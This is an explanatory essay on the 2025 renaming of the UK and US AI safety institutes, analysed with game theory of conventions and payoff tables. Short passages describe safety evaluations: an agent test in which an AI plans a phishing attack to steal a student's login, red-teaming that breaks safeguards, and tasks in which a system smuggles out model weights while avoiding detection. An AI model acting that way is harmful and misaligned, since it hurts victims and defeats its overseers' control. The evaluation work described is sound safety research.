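# The 2025 renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes as a test of self-enforcing cooperation

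## What were the two institutes, and what had they agreed to share by the end of 2024?

The UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute were government bodies that tested advanced AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both began in November 2023. Their governments signed a partnership in April 2024, and in November 2024 the two institutes joined eight other members in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network changed its name in December 2025.

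The episode bears on the theory that countries adopting a common technical standard need nobody to enforce it, because each loses by departing from it alone. The two institutes had set out to build common testing methods, and neither could make the other use them. By the end of January 2025, both governments that had signed the partnership were out of office, so any cooperation that lasted did so under their successors.

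### Evaluations and pre-deployment testing

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government argued that it was not enough for AI companies to test their own models. The companies' tests followed no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. Ministers expected to make better policy once they understood the technology better.

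An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. The UK AI Safety Institute described several techniques in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Automated question sets are the broadest and shallowest. The institute found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% across a series of models between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts spend time probing what a model can do and trying to break its safeguards, the technical measures a developer uses to try to stop it from giving harmful help. The institute and the company Faculty AI found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

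In an uplift study, researchers measure how much more a malicious person could do with a model than with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test models that can use tools and act over many steps. In one example from the research group METR, testers told an agent to steal a student's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched its target and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.

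These evaluations had no pass mark. The institute did not aim to declare any system "safe", and it left the decision to release a model with the developer. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. A promise to share methods with another government was therefore valuable, because that government could not look them up.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public. It gives the developer a chance to fix a problem before many people can exploit it. The tester depends on the developer for access, because the developer usually holds the only copy of the model. The idea had political backing from the start. In November 2023 the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that participants shared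 an ambition to test models before and after deployment and to pass on the results to other countries "where relevant".

### How each institute began

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced in April 2023. The Prime Minister announced the new institute on 26 October 2023, and the government published its functions on 2 November, according to a letter from the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Its three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

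The UK AI Safety Institute was legally part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers had created it by announcement, and no Act of Parliament gave it powers or guaranteed its existence. The government said explicitly that it was not a regulator. Its funding was more secure than its legal standing. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce and promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun pre-deployment testing.

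The UK institute could not force anyone to hand over a model. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute.

The US institute began at almost the same time. On 1 November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the federal agency for measurement science. It is more than 120 years old and usually produces technical standards and guidelines. The department said that day that the new institute would "align and coordinate" its work with the UK's.

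The US institute's legal basis was an executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. Biden's order gave duties to the Department of Commerce, which created the institute to help carry them out. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), which had a section on an AI safety institute, did not become law.

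The US institute spent much of 2024 setting itself up. By October, it had its staff in place, had a consortium of about 280 outside members, and had completed one pre-deployment test, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Its access to models for such tests came from August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, working closely with its UK partner. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

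The US did impose one requirement. The Department of Commerce had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the federal government place demands on private industry, to make developers of the most powerful systems report the results of their own safety tests. Developers did not have to let a government institute run its own tests, and both institutes depended on goodwill for that access.

National security was part of the US institute's work well before it was renamed. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum on national security put the institute at the centre of the federal government's testing of advanced models. A month later NIST announced a taskforce, chaired by the institute, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). Its subjects included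 nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

### The agreements of 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Governments generally use such a document to record their intentions without taking on legal duties. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), fits that practice, as it describes what the institutes "intend" to do. They intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the underlying methods, infrastructure and processes, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to collaborate on technical research, explore staff exchanges, and share information across the breadth of their activities.

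The details are more modest than the headline. The only joint test in the summary covered a publicly accessible model, which either institute could have tested alone and without the developer's special permission. The institutes promised to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts matters because an institute that gets a model under a confidentiality agreement with its developer may not be free to pass on what it finds. The summary contains no timetable, penalty or procedure for settling disputes. It also doesn't mention a common vocabulary, although two teams can hardly share a method for long without agreeing on what its terms mean.

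The U.S. Department of Commerce was warmer in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. It described a "common approach to AI safety testing" and said the institutes would work "seamlessly" together, starting immediately. But it too said only that the institutes intended to carry out the joint test.

Seven weeks later, at a summit in Seoul, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union endorsed a statement, which the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. On methods, they undertook to take steps that included "endeavouring to promote complementarity and interoperability". Methods are interoperable if other institutes can use their results, even if those institutes use different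 methods. The April memorandum's "shared approach" had suggested that the methods would be more alike.

The leaders hoped for a common scientific understanding of "aspects of AI safety". They said their cooperation "may" include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, data sets and criteria. They also stated an ambition to form an international network, and the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for one the same day.

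The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but were not members in their own right, and Kenya was new to the group. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not a member, as Silicon UK noted in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

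In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work. Members planned to advance research, work towards common best practices for testing, find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and include countries at all levels of development. The work on testing "may include" joint tests and the exchange of results. All four areas are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and members committed themselves only "in line with our mandates", meaning the tasks each government had formally given its institute. A government could therefore change what its institute had promised by changing the institute's mandate, without breaking the commitment.

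The members came closest to common terms in a separate joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, they agreed that such assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria do not specify which harms an assessment should cover, or how severe a harm must be to count.

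### What "safety" meant

The Seoul statement, the Network's mission statement and the published summary of the April memorandum all use "safety" throughout without defining it. All three also use the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to describe AI, which comes from the title of Biden's executive order. The phrase suggests that safety and security are different, but the documents don't define the boundary between them.

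The UK had distinguished AI safety from AI security in the institute's founding paper, while conceding that there was "debate and disagreement" about the terms. It defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether those harms were deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security was much narrower, covering the protection of AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. By these definitions, a test of whether a chatbot would help a novice make a chemical weapon belongs to AI safety, because the danger comes from the model's help, not from an attack on the model. The institute's remit included both subjects.

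The institute's early priorities also included social harms. Its founding paper listed large-scale disinformation, privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination alongside cyber-crime, weapons and the loss of human control over AI. In one early evaluation, the institute's researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian instead.

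The US institute's early scope was similar. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the new institute's tasks. In May 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body of company executives, academics and civil-society figures, wrote in *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) that "AI safety is expansive" and covers known harms such as bias and discrimination as well as possible chemical, biological or nuclear catastrophes. The committee urged the institute to work on that basis and warned against concentrating on one kind of risk, but its advice was not binding.

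The broad reading of "safety" therefore had official support in both countries, but the two governments had never written it into a shared text. Leaving it out probably made the agreements easier to sign, since ten members with different mandates could each understand the word in their own way. It also meant that either government could later narrow or drop the word without contradicting anything they had agreed together.

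At the start of 2025 there were four things to lose:

- **A shared name.** The UK, the US, Japan, Canada and Singapore all had an "AI Safety Institute", and the Network had taken its name from them.
- **Shared terms.** These were few: the word "safety" itself, the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and the six qualities of a good risk assessment.
- **Shared methods.** The UK and the US had promised each other a common approach to evaluations, and the Network's members had promised to work towards common practices.
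- **Joint tests.** The two institutes had begun testing models together in late 2024, including a first Network exercise that they led with Singapore.

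## What makes cooperation self-enforcing, and what does the theory predict here?

Neither government could force the other to keep their 2024 agreement. They may not have needed to, according to a theory of conventions that began with the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis. Drivers keep to the same side of the road mainly because each would be in danger on the other side, and some agreements between governments work the same way. Other agreements are more fragile because each side does better by breaking them while the other keeps them, so they usually need monitoring or penalties.

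### How conventions last

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling studied people who wanted to match each other's choices but couldn't communicate. Lewis reports in *Convention* (1969) that they often did much better than chance. They looked for an option that stood out in a way everyone would notice, even if it wasn't the best one. Schelling placed such situations at one end of a spectrum, where the players' interests coincide perfectly. Their interests are completely opposed at the other end and mixed in between.

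Lewis wanted to explain how a solution to a coordination problem becomes a lasting habit. In these problems, the players' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two good ways of matching. If a phone call drops, for example, one person has to ring back while the other waits. If the original caller rang back last time, both will probably expect the same next time. A pattern like this becomes a convention when everyone follows it because they expect the others to, and would follow a different pattern if the others did. *Convention for One* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) says critics have attacked virtually every part of it.

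A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing their own choice alone. Lewis's conventions also require that each player wants the others to keep to the pattern. A government that shares a testing method with a partner wants both of them to keep using it.

Lewis also argued that players can settle on a convention without promising anything, as long as each declares what they currently intend to do, even if they openly keep the right to change their minds. The April 2024 memorandum fits this description, since the two governments wrote only about what their institutes "intend" to do. Such weak wording was enough if the institutes faced a coordination problem, but it gave them almost no protection if each stood to gain by breaking the agreement.

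### Three kinds of situation

The political scientist Arthur Stein applied these ideas to states in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). He argued that self-interested states sometimes prefer to make decisions jointly, for two reasons. Sometimes they want to avoid a bad outcome, such as incompatible railway tracks, and only need to coordinate. In other cases, each state's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off, and they need a more formal kind of cooperation, which he called collaboration. Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), criticised the tendency to treat every cooperation problem as one of collaboration and showed that some have very different properties.

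The tables below apply the distinction to the two institutes, using illustrative payoffs. Each cell lists the UK's payoff first and the US's second, and higher is better.

**Pure coordination.** The institutes have to choose a file format for exchanging test results, and neither minds which one they use.

| | US uses format X | US uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **UK uses format X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
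| **UK uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria: both institutes use X, or both use Y. If both use X and the UK alone switches to Y, its payoff falls from 1 to 0.

The institutes have to choose a common test protocol, which is a coordination problem with distributional conflict. Each prefers its own protocol, which its staff already know, but prefers the other's to having no common protocol.

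| | US uses the UK protocol | US uses the US protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **UK uses the UK protocol** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **UK uses the US protocol** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In a distributional conflict, all sides prefer some common standard to none but disagree about which one to adopt. This can make agreement hard to reach, but once they have settled on a standard, no side gains by abandoning it on its own.

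Power often determines which standard states adopt. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), studied disputes over the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. All the parties would have been worse off without common arrangements, but different arrangements favored different states. The outcome depended mainly on relative bargaining power. Changes in power, usually caused by new technology, set off new disputes.

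The institutes have agreed to share confidential findings. Each would like to receive the other's findings while keeping its own secret, perhaps to protect its relationship with a developer.

| | US shares | US withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **UK shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **UK withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the US does, the UK gets 1 more by withholding, and the same is true for the US. So both withhold and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get by sharing. In Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints his article with slight changes, arms control is a leading example. An arms agreement has to define cheating, make sure each side can detect it, and set out verification procedures.

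One agreement can contain all three situations. The 2024 memorandum covered infrastructure, testing methods and information sharing, and it included no monitoring or penalties. If Stein is right, its promises to share information were the most likely to fail.

Incentives to cooperate can also change over time. Stein describes how countries could once claim radio frequencies with little conflict because there were enough for all. As the number of countries grew and the band became crowded, some newer states came to prefer interference to having no frequency, and they demanded planned allocation in place of the existing system. Two institutes could similarly begin by coordinating and later find that they gain by holding something back.

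### What "self-enforcing" means

An arrangement is self-enforcing if each side keeps to it out of its own interest, with no outside authority or penalty. Stein wrote that any state departing from a coordination arrangement "hurts only itself". That is slightly too strong, because the other side's payoff also falls to 0 in the coordination tables above. The arrangement is still self-enforcing, because the state that leaves doesn't gain.

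Stein added two conditions. A party that leaves must lose something immediately, and the loss must come from the departure itself, not from how others respond. He was distinguishing his idea from that of the economist Lester Telser, who called an agreement self-enforcing if the fear of future losses was enough to prevent cheating. If a government keeps a common testing method because it could not otherwise compare its results with its partner's, the cooperation is self-enforcing in Stein's sense. If it keeps the method because it fears that an angry partner will withdraw from some other agreement, the cooperation meets only Telser's definition. This section and those that follow use Stein's.

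In a collaboration problem, a state gains by cheating secretly while the other side continues to cooperate. Secrecy is useless in a coordination problem, because a state that wants a different standard needs the other side to notice and follow. Stein therefore expected states to depart from coordination publicly, often starting with threats, which they might carry out to force a change even if doing so hurt them.

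Self-enforcement also depends on each side's confidence that the other will cooperate. In one of Lewis's examples, two players each get 3 if they both choose the better option and 1 if they both choose the other. If the first player tries for the better option and the second doesn't, both lose 26. The first player should try for it only if they are more than 90% sure that the second will too. A joint test can carry a similar risk, with smaller stakes, since an institute that commits staff to it wastes their time if its partner withdraws. A change of government could therefore end joint work by making the partner unsure of the other side's commitment, even if both sides still wanted to continue.

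### When a change of government ends a convention

In an illustrative example, two governments share a convention, such as a name, a term or a testing method. Each gains *m* from matching the other. One country then elects a new government, which faces a political penalty *c* for using the old convention, perhaps because its supporters associate that convention with the previous government. A new convention would carry no such penalty.

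If the new government keeps the old convention, it gets *m* − *c*. If it leaves while its partner stays, it gets 0, because it loses the benefit of matching its partner but avoids the political penalty. It therefore leaves only when *c* is greater than *m*, which is 4 in the table.

| What the governments do | New government's payoff if *c* = 2 | New government's payoff if *c* = 6 | Other government's payoff |
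|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old convention | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| The new government leaves alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both adopt a new convention | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the old convention lowers the new government's payoff by 2, that government would lose by leaving alone, so the convention stands. If it lowers the payoff by 6, the new government gains by leaving, and the old convention ends. The other government then gains by following its partner to the new convention, which is worth 4, because keeping the old one by itself is worth 0. Cooperation can therefore survive the end of a particular convention.

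Following is not always worthwhile, because the other government has to retrain staff and rewrite documents. If this costs 1, the government still gains 3 by following. If it costs 5, the government will not follow, and the cooperation ends.

The new government may also want to move when *c* is only 2, because it gets 2 under the old convention and would get 4 if both sides adopted a new one. It could publicly announce that it is leaving, as Stein described, and accept a payoff of 0 for a while in the hope that its partner will follow. Lewis noted that a strong public promise can have a similar effect. If the promise is so firm that the player will keep it whatever happens, the others have to go along. A minister who publicly promises to stop using a word puts foreign partners in that position.

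### Why names should change and methods should stay

Governments gain little from giving their institutes matching names. Two institutes can test a model together whatever they are called, and the European Commission joined the Network without having an "AI Safety Institute". But a name can be a serious political liability, because it appears in every announcement and ministers have to say it in public. If the benefit of matching (*m*) is 1 and the political liability (*c*) is 3, a new government will drop the name. Its partner would gain only 1 by copying the replacement, so the two names could easily stay different.

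Matching methods should be worth more than matching names. A model's score depends partly on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what the model can do at the level the evaluator wants to measure. If two institutes do this differently, they may get different scores from the same model and struggle to tell why. The political cost of a shared method is probably low, since few voters have an opinion about prompts. If *m* is 4 and *c* is 1, the government keeps the method. The theory therefore predicts that the institutes will keep their shared methods even when their names change.

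Technical terms fall between the two. "Safety" was both a working term and a political label, so a new government could see keeping it as a political liability. A term such as "capability elicitation" rarely appears outside technical documents, and testers who share methods need to agree on what it means.

The prediction would be consistent with two institutes using their own methods at home and keeping a common one for joint work. Stein gives the example of air traffic control, where a pilot and a controller can speak any language they share, but English has to be available if they share no other. Such an arrangement between the institutes would be close to the "interoperability" that governments had promised at Seoul to encourage.

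Some methods may also be politically difficult for governments to support. For example, a government that objects to work on social bias might refuse to support the UK institute's career-advice test. The theory would then predict that tests for bias disappear while tests for cyber-attacks and biological weapons continue.

The institutes had only just begun testing models together by January 2025, so there may not have been much of a convention to preserve. Lewis's explanation depends on precedent, and a few joint tests set little of it. If the institutes had not yet settled on common methods, a later difference between them would show that they failed to create a convention, not that one broke down.

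Nobody has measured the value of matching (*m*) or the political cost (*c*) for these institutes. It would be easy, but circular, to infer that the name had a high political cost because the governments dropped it, and then count the change as support for the theory. A fair test has to estimate *m* from what joint work requires and *c* from how visible and contested the shared feature is. The name changes are weak evidence because they prompted the question, and the institutes' methods and joint tests would be better evidence.

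### What each account predicts

The table applies the three situations to the five things the following sections examine. Joint testing means two or more institutes evaluate the same model together, or under an agreed common protocol.

| | Self-enforcing coordination | Coordination with distributional conflict | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names** | A government drops a politically costly name, and joint work continues | The side with more power promotes its own label, and others copy it | No clear prediction, because nobody gains by secretly changing a name |
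| **Technical terms** | Politically costly words may go, but working terms keep their shared meaning | The stronger side's terms spread | Both sides keep the words, but each interprets them in the way that asks least of it |
| **Methods** | They stay compatible without monitoring | They stay compatible but move towards the stronger side's methods | They quietly drift apart unless somebody checks |
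| **Joint tests** | They continue without penalties | They may stop during a dispute and resume on one side's terms | Each side contributes less or withholds findings, and the tests decline |
| **Publication** | Each institute keeps its partner informed, though not necessarily the public | Each publishes early to establish its own method as the standard | Each withholds its own results while using the other's |

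The evidence would count against self-enforcing coordination if one institute lost nothing by abandoning a useful shared method that did it little political harm, or if the institutes cooperated only after somebody introduced monitoring or penalties. If a new government dropped a politically harmful method, that would be consistent with the theory, which predicts that a convention ends when *c* exceeds *m*.

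An explanation based on distributional conflict needs evidence that the two governments disagreed over which standard to use. It would fail if neither government cared which one they adopted, or if the common standard didn't move towards what the side with more bargaining power preferred. The US probably had more bargaining power, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

If both institutes kept contributing for years without monitoring, even though each could have held back unnoticed, "collaboration problem" would be a poor description of their relationship. A lack of reported breaches is not enough to show this, because secret cheating is hard for outsiders to see. Whether the partner keeps sharing may be better evidence, since an institute that suspects it is giving more than it receives has a reason to share less.

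Publication is the hardest item to interpret. An institute can keep its partner fully informed without publishing anything, and the UK institute kept the details of its methods confidential from the start. If an institute stopped publishing, that would count against self-enforcing coordination only if it also stopped sharing privately. Published results also benefit readers who publish nothing in return, so publication is more like a collaboration problem, even between institutes that coordinate well on methods.

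### Why persistence is not proof

If the institutes' methods stayed the same after 2025, that would fit the theory but wouldn't prove that the arrangement was self-enforcing, because each institute might have used those methods anyway. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony, and Stein uses "harmonious interests" for cases in which each side's preferred choice already suits the other, so there is nothing to enforce. Stein accepts that some common standards, possibly including the common calendar, might exist for this reason.

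An institute might also keep a method to compare new models with those it tested in earlier years. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate their past and future selves. The paper is about individuals, but the same reasoning could apply to an institute. If so, the institute would keep its method even if its foreign partner closed.

Stein expected behaviour to lag behind changes in interests, so an institute might continue a joint project for months after cooperation had stopped serving its government's interests. A joint test completed early in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence that cooperation still serves those interests than one the institutes planned and began a year later.

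Fear of the other side's reaction could also hold an agreement together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may each cooperate as long as the other does, and how critics argue that reproach and other social penalties help keep conventions in place. Either mechanism could preserve a shared method without meeting Stein's definition. Stein doubted that repetition was enough in international politics, because states can't count on playing forever and often have too much to lose if the other side cheats. The UK and the US were unlikely to disappear, but an institute created by ministerial announcement or under an executive order could not count on a long future.

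The most useful evidence comes from moments when one institute changed its approach. If coordination was self-enforcing, the other institute should have adjusted to match, or the first should have immediately lost something, such as the ability to compare results. If neither happened, the institutes were probably using similar methods for separate reasons.

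## What did each government change in 2025?

The UK government changed its institute's name and mandate in February 2025, and the US government did the same in June. Both institutes kept their work on the most dangerous uses of AI, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but lost the task of studying bias and discrimination. The UK added a team on crime, while the US Secretary of Commerce wanted his institute to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

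### The UK announcement

Peter Kyle, the UK's Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He described the institute's staff as scientists working on the most serious emerging risks. He said they studied whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it could undermine human control. He also said they were "not looking into freedom of speech" and did not decide what counted as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

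He gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or open (available for anyone to download). The institute's founding paper had already included open-source systems and had not restricted the institute to models from particular countries.

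Kyle said the UK could not discuss the results of these tests publicly but would share them with its allies. The institute could therefore inform partners such as the US without publishing the results.

In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, spoke of a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since it began, said it had focused on security from the start.

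On 24 February, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. It had a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance, which aims to make sure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not name, in either document, another body that would test the most advanced models for bias.

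The letter and the statement also named the institute's security partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. These partnerships extended an existing plan, since the founding paper had already committed the institute to drawing on defence and security expertise.

None of these documents announced a new budget or a change in staff numbers. Kyle claimed only that the UK had the world's largest government team working on AI's capabilities and risks.

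### How far the UK institute's work changed

The institute's 2023 founding paper gives a baseline for testing Kyle's claim that the work would not change. The institute planned to evaluate how AI could help malicious users, harm society or escape human control, and how well systems' safeguards worked.

After the renaming, the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. On 6 May 2025 the trade association techUK (2025) called the agenda "recently published", so it appeared within three months of Kyle's speech.

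The institute kept most of its original work. Its cyber team had built more than 80 automated evaluations and also used experts to find the upper limit of what a model could do. Another team tried to break models' safeguards. The institute still studied chemical and biological risks, under the heading "dual-use science", but withheld the details.

The institute also continued its research on loss of control. It had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system had to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection. Other teams worked on ways to restrict AI systems that might act against their developers and to stop them from trying.

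This contradicts an early press account. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer appeared to focus on "AI running amok". His article first appeared on 13 February, the day before Kyle's speech in Munich. The press release does not mention loss of control, but Kyle called it potentially "catastrophic" in the speech. Ten days later he warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves".

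Meyer's point about bias was better supported. He noted that the institute had worked on the risk of AI reinforcing social biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited researchers to apply for grants on such subjects. In its November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", including social harms. Hogarth leaves this out when he describes the institute as devoted to security from the start.

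The priorities in the 2025 agenda include some social questions, but not bias, discrimination or privacy. One team ran experiments on whether AI could manipulate or deceive people. Another, new in 2025, planned to study how society would cope with the spread of AI, including its effects on jobs and people's overreliance on it.

The institute had once tested whether a model gave different career advice to teenagers from richer and poorer families. In its new agenda, it planned to test whether asking AI for advice about careers, health or relationships improved or harmed people's wellbeing. It no longer listed unequal treatment as something to measure.

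The agenda was a plan, and the institute said it could not publish the full scope of its work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on both loss of control and societal impacts, which is some evidence that the institute followed through on the plan.

The new team's work on crime went beyond the cyber-crime mentioned in the founding paper to include offences such as fraud. In one evaluation described in the agenda, the institute and its government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, including how to embezzle money from a company without getting caught. They gave rewordings of these requests to several models, and a language model graded each response as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test used only text and single requests, and it measured whether models complied, not whether their answers would help a criminal succeed.

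The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* reported that the institute was extending its evaluations to images, audio and video. It had also built tools to look for signs of misuse in anonymised records of how people use AI. In July, five months after Kyle announced the team, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

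Kyle's claim was therefore mostly right about the institute's technical work but wrong about its scope. He also used "security" in a new sense. The founding paper had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, whereas Kyle meant serious dangers that AI might create, most of which would have counted as safety risks under the founding paper's definitions.

### The US institute before its renaming

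The US institute lost its original mandate several months before it was renamed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and on 23 January he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The institute survived because the Department of Commerce had set it up inside NIST, but the department did not announce new tasks for it until June.

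Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had left by then, according to the *US AI Safety Institute* entry on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

The US institute's staff also faced the threat of dismissal. On the first day of the new administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing employees who were still on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that this status applies to newly hired civil servants and to some who have been transferred or promoted, and does not indicate poor performance. Employees on probation are much easier to fire than other federal employees, so the institute was especially exposed because it had hired most of its staff within the past year.

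In February, Axios reported that NIST staff expected 497 roles to be cut. *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Axios's sources feared the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". The number was a forecast and included semiconductor staff, so we can't tell from it how many people the institute actually lost. Fortune (2025) noted that deep cuts would not fit well with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, who had used his confirmation hearing to praise NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

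The first reported change to the institute's language came in March, when the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. According to the summary of that report in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

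Smith relied on Wired, so her article does not independently confirm the report. In July, the administration recommended that NIST remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. That recommendation makes the reported March instructions plausible, but they remain less certain than the changes the government announced itself.

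### Lutnick's new mandate

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's testing agreements with companies were already voluntary, and Lutnick wanted future agreements to be voluntary too.

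The department gave the renamed institute six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
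- Assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that could let someone misuse a system.
- Develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with other parts of the government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
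- Represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

Much of this continued existing work. The institute already tested models under voluntary agreements, and it had chaired a national security taskforce with the same three departments since November 2024. A week later, NIST's acting director confirmed in a presentation that the institute would continue to operate within NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

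The clearest additions were the tasks on foreign systems, foreign regulation and dominance in standards. The institute already had international ambitions. Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Kelly spoke of making it "the leading safety institute in the world". But she also wanted to work with like-minded countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that her institute had talked to allies about giving companies a level playing field across borders. The 2025 mandate instead has the US defend its own companies against other countries' rules.

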